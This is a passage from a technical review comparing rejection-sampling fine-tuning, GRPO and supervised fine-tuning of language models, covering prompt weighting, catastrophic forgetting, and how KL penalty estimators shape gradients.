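| Failures only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

Training on both passes and failures performed close to GRPO everywhere except on Countdown with the larger model. It also roughly matched GRPO on GSM8K with two bigger models, scoring 83.7% against 82.4% with DeepSeekMath-7B and 91.5% against 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. Training on passes alone, which corresponds to RFT, gave much more varied results. On Countdown it beat GRPO by 6 points with the smaller model but trailed it by 18 with the larger one. Differences between these methods seem hard to detect on GSM8K, since even training on failures alone worked there.

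### How much each prompt counts

RFT matches the policy gradient only if every passing sample stays in the data. A prompt with a 90% pass rate then supplies nine times as many training examples as a prompt with a 10% pass rate. Developers may give each prompt equal weight to avoid this imbalance, but that changes the objective. Averaging ∇ log π over a prompt's passing samples gives ∇p / p, the gradient of log p, where p is the prompt's pass rate.

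GRPO instead divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a pass-or-fail reward and a large group, this is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model passes on that prompt. All three methods follow ∇p on each prompt but weight it differently, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) identifies the function of p that each method approximately maximises.

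| Method | Maximises | Weight on ∇p | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, or RFT with every pass kept | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RFT with equal weight per prompt | log p | 1 / p | 10 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | arcsin √p | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 3.33 | 3.33 |

RFT with equal weight per prompt therefore favours the hard prompt over the easy one by a factor of nine, while GRPO favours neither.

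These weights alone don't give the size of the update, because ∇p shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer, ∇p equals p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. The GRPO update is then 0.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.5 at p = 0.5. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes ∇p and concludes that GRPO de-emphasises hard prompts, whereas *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* says that GRPO upweights them. The two papers agree about the algorithm. GRPO's update is smaller on hard prompts than on medium ones, but the plain policy gradient falls more sharply between the two.

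The factor of 10 also assumes plenty of samples. A prompt with no passing sample contributes nothing, and according to *RL2ML* (2026), averaging over the passing samples among N gives an expected gradient that matches only the first N terms of a series for log p. The effective weight is (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p. At p = 0.1, this weight is 3.4 with four samples, about the same as GRPO's, and approaches 10 only with several dozen samples. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) finds that a version with a baseline, which also uses the failures, matches only the first N − 1 terms.

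So filtering and GRPO can weight prompts differently even when the samples are fresh. The evidence so far suggests that this difference matters less in practice than where the samples come from.

### A controlled comparison

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) is the most direct test of whether RFT can match GRPO when both get the same data. It examines the theory that GRPO outperforms RFT because of data selection. If all the responses to a prompt pass or all fail, every advantage is zero, so GRPO learns only from prompts of intermediate difficulty. If this selection fully explains the gap, RFT should catch up when a developer selects the same prompts for it.

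The task was a synthetic one that Bauer and colleagues had designed. A typical problem starts with the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts:

- **Easy:** 100 problems that the base model solved at least six times out of eight.
- **Mixed:** 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems, where hard means at most one success out of eight.
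- **Curated:** the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved between one and seven times out of eight.

For RFT, 192 responses to each prompt were sampled once from the base model, which was then trained for several passes over the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps with 64 fresh responses per step. Both methods used the same answer checker and length limit, and both trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 runs, covering nine settings for each prompt set, but ran GRPO with a single borrowed recipe, so poor tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks its most probable token, averaged over three seeds. The base model scored 67.3%.

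| Prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

GRPO had more samples than RFT on the curated prompts (19,200 against 14,016), but both had the same number on the other two sets, where GRPO's lead was nearly as large. GRPO's answers were also longer and hit the length limit more often, which counted as a failure. Even if every RFT answer that hit the limit had been correct and every such GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from a set of longer, harder problems because too many GRPO answers hit the limit.

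Selecting prompts didn't help RFT. Before training anything, Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of the gap, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed ones. This is weak evidence of harm, because scores vary by about as much when a model is rerun on another machine. Still, there is a reason to expect some harm, because curation removed 20 hard prompts that the base model had failed eight times out of eight. With 192 attempts, the base model had solved at least 15 of them, and RFT could use these rare successes as training data.

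Hard problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's gain with mixed prompts and 76% with curated ones. The base model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, but didn't make new problems solvable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 sampled test problems, the base model solved 98 at least once, and the GRPO models about 96.

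RFT did raise accuracy when the model sampled its tokens at random, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a GRPO run that rewarded the model only for stating a final answer clearly, whether or not the answer was correct, raised that accuracy to 60.3%, while lowering accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token. RFT may therefore have taught the model little more than how to finish its answers properly.

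The derivation suggests why RFT achieved so little. Fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered output has an average gradient of zero, so the training signal comes only from removing failed samples. On a prompt with a 90% pass rate, the filter removes only 10% of the samples, and the rest are nearly the same as what the model already writes. Passing samples from hard prompts carry much more signal each, but they made up only 595 of the 7,961 passing samples in the mixed set. RFT fixes that share before training starts, whereas under GRPO a hard prompt yields more passing samples as the model improves.

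Chaudhry also ran RFT in three rounds on the curated prompts to measure the effect of fresher data, drawing new samples from the latest model for the second and third rounds. The final model scored 70.1%, which closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. This estimate is rough because the three-round version also trained for more steps on more samples, and the gain is again not much larger than the variation between machines. The remaining 70% could come from training on failures, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, GRPO's higher learning rate or its weighting of prompts.

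### Why other studies found almost no gap

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about filtering. They trained on about 860,000 mathematics problems and tuned every method. Their filtered method, RAFT, is RFT with new samples from the current policy at every iteration. RAFT++ adds PPO-style importance weights and clipping to correct for the policy changing while it trains on a batch. "Reinforce" is the plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1, and Reinforce-Rej also drops prompts whose responses all pass or all fail. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

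| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ trains only on successful responses, yet it scored within a point of GRPO on both models. Correcting for samples from a slightly older version of the model raised the score on Qwen by 3.8 points, but using importance weights without clipping hurt performance.

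Training on failed responses could also hurt performance. Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ on both models, and most of the improvement from Reinforce to GRPO came from removing the prompts on which every response failed. Dividing by the standard deviation then added very little. Since that division creates GRPO's weighting of prompts, this is decent evidence that the weighting has little effect when samples are fresh and prompts are plentiful.

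RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link this to a rapid fall in the policy's entropy, which left it exploring fewer kinds of solution. This difference could arise even if the two methods had the same average gradient, because sampling noise alone can lower entropy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, both correct and each with a probability of 50%. Training only on correct responses raises the probability of whichever one the policy samples. The average update is zero, but any single update makes the two probabilities unequal, and over many steps one response can end up with most of the probability. GRPO would make no update here, because every response in the group is correct. When Xiong's team loosened the clipping to keep entropy up, RAFT++ improved in the later stages of training.

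Samineni and colleagues cite these results as support for including failed samples, and incorrectly describe Reinforce-Rej as leaving them out. Reinforce-Rej keeps the failed samples for any prompt that also has a passing one, so it is almost the same as their own filtered method. Both studies therefore found that this simple policy gradient does about as well as GRPO, and neither result is about RFT.

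Chaudhry's results don't contradict these studies, because the main RFT runs sampled from the base model only once. Together, the comparisons suggest that this is an important difference, though not the only one.

| Comparison | Source of the passing samples | GRPO's lead over training on passes only |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | Current policy | 0.2 and 0.8 points |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT | Current policy | 4.0 and 2.5 points |
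| Samineni and colleagues, GSM8K, Qwen models | Current policy | 4.2 and 3.3 points |
| Samineni and colleagues, Countdown, Qwen models | Current policy | −6.3 and 17.9 points |
| Chaudhry, three rounds | Latest model, three times | 7.7 points |
| Chaudhry, one round | Base model, once | 8.4 to 10.9 points |
| Wu and colleagues, RFT | Base model, once | 8.0 points |

The last row comes from a separate experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions and trained on the correct ones. GRPO scored 32.0% and RFT 24.0%, which makes it less likely that Chaudhry found a gap only because of using 100 prompts. DFT on the same filtered answers scored 35.4%, so training on old samples isn't always worse than GRPO. But this test also sampled at temperature 1.0, which would favour DFT if its main effect is to sharpen the model, and Wu's team don't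 report tuning GRPO.

The Countdown results are harder to interpret. Although the samples were fresh, training the larger Qwen model only on passing samples scored 18 points below GRPO. Adding the failing samples recovered 12 of those points, but with the smaller model it lowered the score by 6 points. Samineni and colleagues don't report multiple seeds for these runs, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

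Three refreshes may be too few. Chaudhry's model took around 650 training steps between refreshes, far more than the 100 that Lanchantin's team found harmless for DPO in mathematics. Running RFT on Chaudhry's prompts with new samples at every step, once with the failures and once without, would settle most of this. Chaudhry also suggests capping the number of samples per prompt, so that easy problems can't dominate the data. That would take little compute and would test whether RFT's weakness on hard problems comes from how it weights them.

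## Effects beyond the trained task

With fresh samples, GRPO and filtered fine-tuning can reach nearly the same accuracy on the task they train for, but methods that score equally on that task can still affect a model's other abilities differently. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, and two of their recipes each averaged 67.4% on the test. On six unrelated benchmarks, the model averaged 65.0% before training, 64.4% after one recipe and 54.3% after the other. Researchers call such a loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

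### Many policies with the same score

A pass-or-fail reward gives every passing response the same score, so all policies that always pass earn the same reward. The policy that training reaches depends on the data and the optimization path.

Suppose a model initially gives a familiar correct answer 40% of the time, an unfamiliar correct answer 10%, and a wrong answer 50%. The table shows three other policies, each correct 99% of the time. The results for SFT and policy gradient assume simple gradient steps and a separate parameter for each answer.

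| Policy | Familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer | Wrong answer | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| SFT on the unfamiliar answer | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.16 |
| Plain policy gradient | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.76 |
| Closest to the starting model | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.64 |

These policies could behave differently on other prompts, because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If SFT teaches an unfamiliar wording or format on one task, the change can spread to other tasks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows how this can happen in a simplified model with one-token answers. Even if every demonstration is correct, SFT also fits the demonstrations' style, which can shift the boundary between answers with different meanings. Exact reinforcement learning updates avoid this if the model starts with no preference between styles.

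### Forgetting at matched scores

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, while SFT used demonstrations, written by DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and instruction following. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

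Shenfeld's team trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each could reach. A single run of each would have been a poor comparison, because the learning rate affects both. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell. The difference was largest in mathematics.

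Of the quantities they tested, KL(π_ref ‖ π) best predicted forgetting across training methods. Here π_ref is the model before training, and the divergence is measured on prompts from the new task. The RLHF penalty uses the opposite order, KL(π ‖ π_ref). In the language models, a quadratic function of KL(π_ref ‖ π) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

### The digit-parity experiment

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task, because training language models to convergence takes a lot of compute. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images each of handwritten digits and clothing. For digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

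GRPO rewarded any label with the right parity. SFT used fixed labels, and one version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network initially gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. A policy that raises every even label to 19.8% gets the parity right 99% of the time, and so does one that raises 0 to 95% and cuts the other even labels to 1% each. The KL divergence from the initial network, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 0.14 for the first policy and 2.01 for the second.

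Plotted against KL divergence, forgetting followed the same curve for GRPO and for two different sets of SFT labels, with an R² of 0.96. KL divergence computed in the other order fit almost as well, at 0.93. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved fit much worse, at 0.34 to 0.58.

If the divergence causes the forgetting, SFT should cause less forgetting when its labels keep the divergence small. Shenfeld's team calculated, for each image, the always-correct distribution closest to the starting network's, and sampled "oracle" labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than GRPO. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a GRPO-trained network matched GRPO's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this task, then, the labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

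The oracle is the starting network's own distribution with the wrong labels removed, so sampling from it amounts to RFT with a single batch of samples from the starting model. This method has worked much less well with language models.

### Fresh samples or negative examples

GRPO might forget less than SFT because it trains on fresh samples or because it also learns from wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

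| Method | Source of responses | Lowers wrong responses | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No | Low |
| SFT | External demonstrations | No | High |
| SimPO | External models | Yes | High |

1–0 Reinforce, which is filtered fine-tuning with new samples at every step, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO and kept the model similarly close to its starting point. This is good evidence that fresh samples matter more than negative examples, although it comes from one task. SimPO's wrong responses came from another model, so the experiment doesn't show how offline training on the model's own mistakes would compare.

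### Whether policy gradient finds the closest policy

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. Of all distributions that always pass, the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the starting model's distribution with failing responses removed. A policy-gradient step moves the policy towards its own current distribution with the failures removed, which is always nearby. SFT moves it towards the distribution that the demonstrations came from, which may be far away. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the always-passing policy closest to the starting model.

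The proof describes repeated RFT better than GRPO because it assumes that training fits each filtered target almost completely before moving to the next. Plain policy gradient takes one small step instead, and makes larger changes to answers the model already gives often. In the earlier example, it leaves the unfamiliar answer at 3%, while the closest policy has it at 20%.

The theorem's conditions also conflict if read literally, because they require every policy to give every response some probability and at least one policy to never fail. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's geometric condition. The example still supports the weaker claim that policy gradient tends to stay much closer to the starting model than SFT on unfamiliar answers does.

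### The disagreement with Lai and colleagues

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on a task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. SFT also reduced the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%.

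The models in this comparison did not learn equally well. On questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's.

Lai's team tested whether the KL penalty explained GRPO's advantage. Removing it barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable and needed restarts. They concluded that the advantage comes from the variance of the rewards. Their theorem concerns "forgetting risk", which measures how strongly an update moves the parameters that earlier tasks depend on:

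expected risk of a reinforcement learning update = reward variance × risk of the SFT update + an error term

For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.25, so reinforcement learning should make gentler updates if the error term is small, but it isn't always small. For example, if a prompt has one right and one wrong answer and the policy is right 90% of the time, the risk is 0.010 for the SFT update and 0.066 for the reinforcement learning update, up to a shared factor. The variance term accounts for only 0.0009 of the reinforcement learning risk.

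The explanation fits GRPO particularly badly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance in the formula. RLOO doesn't include this division, yet it caused 2.1 points of forgetting, about as much as GRPO.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation has better support here than Lai's. They interpret Lai's account as crediting negative examples with limiting forgetting, and point out that 1–0 Reinforce forgot little without using any. Lai's experiments can't rule out the source of the data as the cause, because all of the reinforcement learning methods they tested sampled from the current policy.

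### Tests with other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also attribute smaller losses on other tasks to training on samples from the current policy. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and the Countdown puzzle. SFT and GRPO had the most similar scores on the trained task when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on general-knowledge questions. SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy by 9.4 points and GRPO raised it by 8.4, but accuracy on other tasks fell by 14.6 points with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO.

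REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, often produced smaller gains on the trained task than GRPO but usually caused about as little forgetting. The exception was instruction following, where Llama 3.1 8B's performance on other tasks fell by 7.7 points with REINFORCE, compared with 3.4 with GRPO and 27.8 with SFT. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on instruction following.

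Chen and colleagues explain the pattern through the two orders of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning uses the reverse order, which, unlike the forward order used in SFT, lets a policy concentrate on responses it can already reach. Usually that would make reinforcement learning more likely to abandon old behaviour, and in their simulations it did so when the policy could represent only a single cluster of responses. When old and new behaviour had separate clusters, reinforcement learning could move the new cluster and leave the old one mostly unchanged, though it also began to forget when the new target was far away.

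RFT on samples from the starting model caused severe forgetting, unlike SFT on the oracle labels. With Llama 3.2 1B and general-knowledge questions, accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, more than the 28.9 points lost with the larger model's responses. One likely reason is that a few long responses are a poor sample of everything the model could write, so the model also learns their accidental features, which a digit label doesn't have. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch prevented most of the forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO did.

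Their results weaken the case for KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. Across tasks and the two smaller models, the correlation was only 0.52. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after RFT on general-knowledge questions with a divergence of 3.0, while Llama 3.2 1B lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown with a divergence of 70.6. KL divergence may predict forgetting better within a task than between tasks, where responses differ in length and kind. Within every task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting for both models.

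Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more earlier ability than SFT despite a larger divergence. Reinforcement learning kept 72.5% of the attention heads they had identified as important in the original 3-billion-parameter model, and SFT kept 59.0%. They measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, so the study doesn't directly test Shenfeld's result. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the two methods weren't separate alternatives.

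### Forgetting after SFT with better settings

Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from its settings. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with the SFT learning rates from the released training script, then lowered SFT's learning rate and batch size. Smaller batches allow more updates per epoch, which helps a model learn at a lower learning rate. Each cell in the table gives the change in points on the new task, then the average change on other tasks.

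| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

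On general knowledge, gentler SFT taught the larger model as much as GRPO did and preserved slightly more of what it already knew. With the smaller model, GRPO still caused less forgetting on both tasks and taught more general knowledge. Joshi's team didn't search for better GRPO settings, so GRPO may also improve with tuning.

This seriously undermines claims that SFT causes forgetting because its data come from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but with RFT data rather than the larger model's responses. They found that the model forgot less but didn't learn the new task as well.

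This objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues because they compared many SFT settings, including low learning rates and small batches. But their results are hard to reconcile with Joshi's on the same kind of chemistry questions. Shenfeld's team reports that SFT must forget substantially to reach high accuracy at 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34.6 points while losing only 1.4 points across nine earlier abilities. Choosing the settings that maximised chemistry accuracy would have gained another 2.2 points but lost 7.1 more points elsewhere. The two studies measured retention with different sets of tests, and Joshi's team didn't run GRPO on chemistry.

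The choice of demonstrations also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more than Qwen3-14B-Base after SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B. It attributes the difference to Qwen demonstrations fitting a Qwen student better. But Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been instruction-tuned, so it had more capabilities to lose. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B forgot more than Qwen2.5-7B on all three tasks, even though the demonstrations came from another Llama model.

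Some of what researchers count as forgetting may be a failure to answer in the right form. At the highest learning rates in Joshi's experiments, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that required written responses but by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. Training can also change how a model represents text internally. Shenfeld's team compared the original and trained models' representations of ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, using a score on which 1 means very high similarity. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

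### Refusals and truthfulness

Training on an unrelated task can also erode safety behaviour, even when the data contains no opposing pairs of refusals like those that caused likelihood displacement in DPO. Joshi and colleagues make a comparison at matched scores, although they use self-distillation instead of reinforcement learning. Self-distillation is a form of on-policy distillation, so it uses fresh samples but no reward. The expert is a slowly updated copy of the model that is given the demonstration.

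With settings chosen for both learning and retention, SFT and self-distillation each scored 69.8% on tool use.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 77.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21.5 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 65.8 | 60.6 |

Self-distillation was clearly better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. It was slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score or the average on other tasks would miss these differences. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the match in scores is approximate.

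### Generalisation and diversity

Applying a new ability to unfamiliar tasks is different from retaining old ones. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO on abductive reasoning, or inferring the best explanation for some observations. Both methods used the same pool of training tasks, the same response format and the same kind of added weights. GRPO, whose reward didn't score the reasoning process, beat SFT on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

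That supports the view that reinforcement learning generalises better, but the SFT model had to imitate synthetic explanations, and their quality could explain some of the gap. The two models were also trained on the same tasks without being matched on their scores, so the GRPO model may have done better on unfamiliar tasks partly because it had learned the training tasks better.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the theoretical effects of reinforcement learning and SFT on strategy diversity. Under its assumptions, reinforcement learning amplifies every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT leaves a positive probability only on the demonstrated ones. SFT on varied demonstrations could therefore produce more diversity than SFT on a single style, and could add strategies the model would almost never have tried.

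A model may stop using a strategy even when training leaves it possible. In the example with two correct answers, plain policy gradient at first raises the unfamiliar answer from 10% to about 11%, then reduces it to 3% as the familiar answer takes over. The pass rate rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal this loss of variety. Chaudhry's test with 64 attempts per problem shows only that GRPO models could still find at least one correct answer. A direct test of variety would count distinct correct solutions from SFT and GRPO models with the same accuracy.

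## The same objective implemented in different ways

Two developers can choose the same objective, data and starting model and still train different policies, because their code computes different gradients. The equivalence proofs assume exact optimisation of the stated objective, but training code estimates the KL penalty from a few samples, generates text with one program and computes gradients with another, and averages the loss over tokens in one of several ways.

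### Estimating the KL penalty

KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over every response the policy could write, so developers estimate it from samples. Let L be log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for a sampled response y. Programmers commonly use three estimators:

- k1 = L
- k2 = L² / 2
- k3 = L + e^(−L) − 1

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. k3 has the same average because e^(−L) equals π_ref / π, which averages to 1 over the policy's own samples. k3 also usually varies less from sample to sample than k1. The average of k2 differs slightly from the KL divergence, but is close to it when the two policies are similar.

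An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. When the policy's parameters change, the estimate for each response changes, and so does the chance of sampling that response. The true gradient includes both effects:

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ∇L + average of (L × ∇ log π)

The reference policy doesn't change during training, so ∇L is ∇ log π. This averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so only the second part is left.

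GRPO adds the estimate to the loss. Standard software then differentiates the estimate while treating the samples as fixed, so it misses the change in what the policy samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences for each estimator:

- **k1:** The gradient is ∇ log π, which averages to zero. The penalty adds noise and doesn't restrain the policy at all.
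- **k2:** The gradient is L × ∇ log π, which averages to exactly the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref).
- **k3:** The gradient is ∇ log π − (π_ref / π) × ∇ log π. The first term averages to zero. In the second, the ratio turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference policy's. The result is minus the average of ∇ log π over π_ref, which is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

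The gradient of k3 comes entirely from its correction term, e^(−L) − 1, so doubling that term would double the gradient but leave the average value of k3 unchanged.

PPO traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward instead. The code then treats the estimate as a plain number and multiplies it by ∇ log π. With k1 this gives L × ∇ log π, the correct gradient, but k2 and k3 now give the wrong one.

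The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the reference policy splits its probability 50/50 and the trained policy 90/10. The gradients are with respect to the log-odds of the more common response. A positive gradient means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, and a negative one means it pushes the policy further away. The true gradient is 0.20.

| Estimator | Average value (true KL is 0.37) | Gradient when used as a loss | Gradient when used in the reward |
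|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
| k2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| k3 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

In the reward, k3 has the wrong sign here because it is never negative and is largest for responses the policy has made rare. The trained policy produces the second response only 10% of the time. k1 gives that response a bonus of 1.61, which trains the policy to produce it more often, while k3 gives it a penalty of 2.39.

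Using k3 in the loss at least moves the policy in the right direction, but it leads to a different optimum. In the earlier example with a good and a poor response, the reference policy gives the good one a probability of 9.1%. With β at 0.5, DPO and RLHF both raise that to 42.5%, while the best policy under the forward KL penalty gives it 57.9%. With β at 0.1 the order reverses, with 99.95% under the standard objective and 91.0% under the forward penalty. So a developer who runs GRPO with its usual penalty isn't optimising the objective in the DPO proof, even with unlimited data.

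These derivations treat a response as a single choice. Most code sums a separate estimate for each token, and Tang and Munos show that this leaves out another part of the gradient. An early token affects which tokens come later, and so how far the policy departs from the reference in the rest of the response. Even k2 gives only part of the gradient when applied token by token. Placing k1 in the reward avoids this problem if each token's update includes the penalties on later tokens.

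### How much the estimator matters

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 and k3, placing each in either the loss or the reward. Their results mostly match the theory:

- k1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β. Where training was stable, Qwen did about as well as it did with no penalty.
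- k3 in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every β they tried.
- k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward were both stable.

Of the two stable versions, putting k1 in the reward produced better models. With β at 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.1% higher on college science questions. Llama's were 15.9% and 3.7% higher.

Some of this gap may come from a difference in penalty strength, because the same β restrains a policy by different amounts under the two versions, and both did better with a smaller β. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting training reward against the KL divergence the policy had reached. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to the reference for the two orders of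 KL divergence to be nearly equal. In the two-response example, a policy at 55/45 has a gradient of 0.050 under both versions.

The difference was large when the two policies started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence on the smaller model's own samples. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. A gradient that also included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster. The choice of estimator therefore probably matters little in short, strongly restrained runs, and more in distillation or long runs.

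A penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to its exact gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples from older policies, none of the four versions of the penalty had the correct gradient. The two that had been stable before still prevented the instability that appeared without a penalty.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Developers usually generate responses with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software. Given the same weights and text, the two should assign the same probability to every token, but the probabilities differ slightly because computers round after each operation, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an extreme example from a 4-bit number format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5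 + (0.5 + 2) is 2.

As Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out, this mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities makes nominally on-policy training off-policy, even without a deliberate delay between sampling and updates. Small differences also compound across tokens. If the trainer gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler does, the whole response is 2.7 times as probable under the trainer.

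The average error per token is small, but some errors are very large. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tokens that one program gave a probability near 1 and the other gave a probability near 0.

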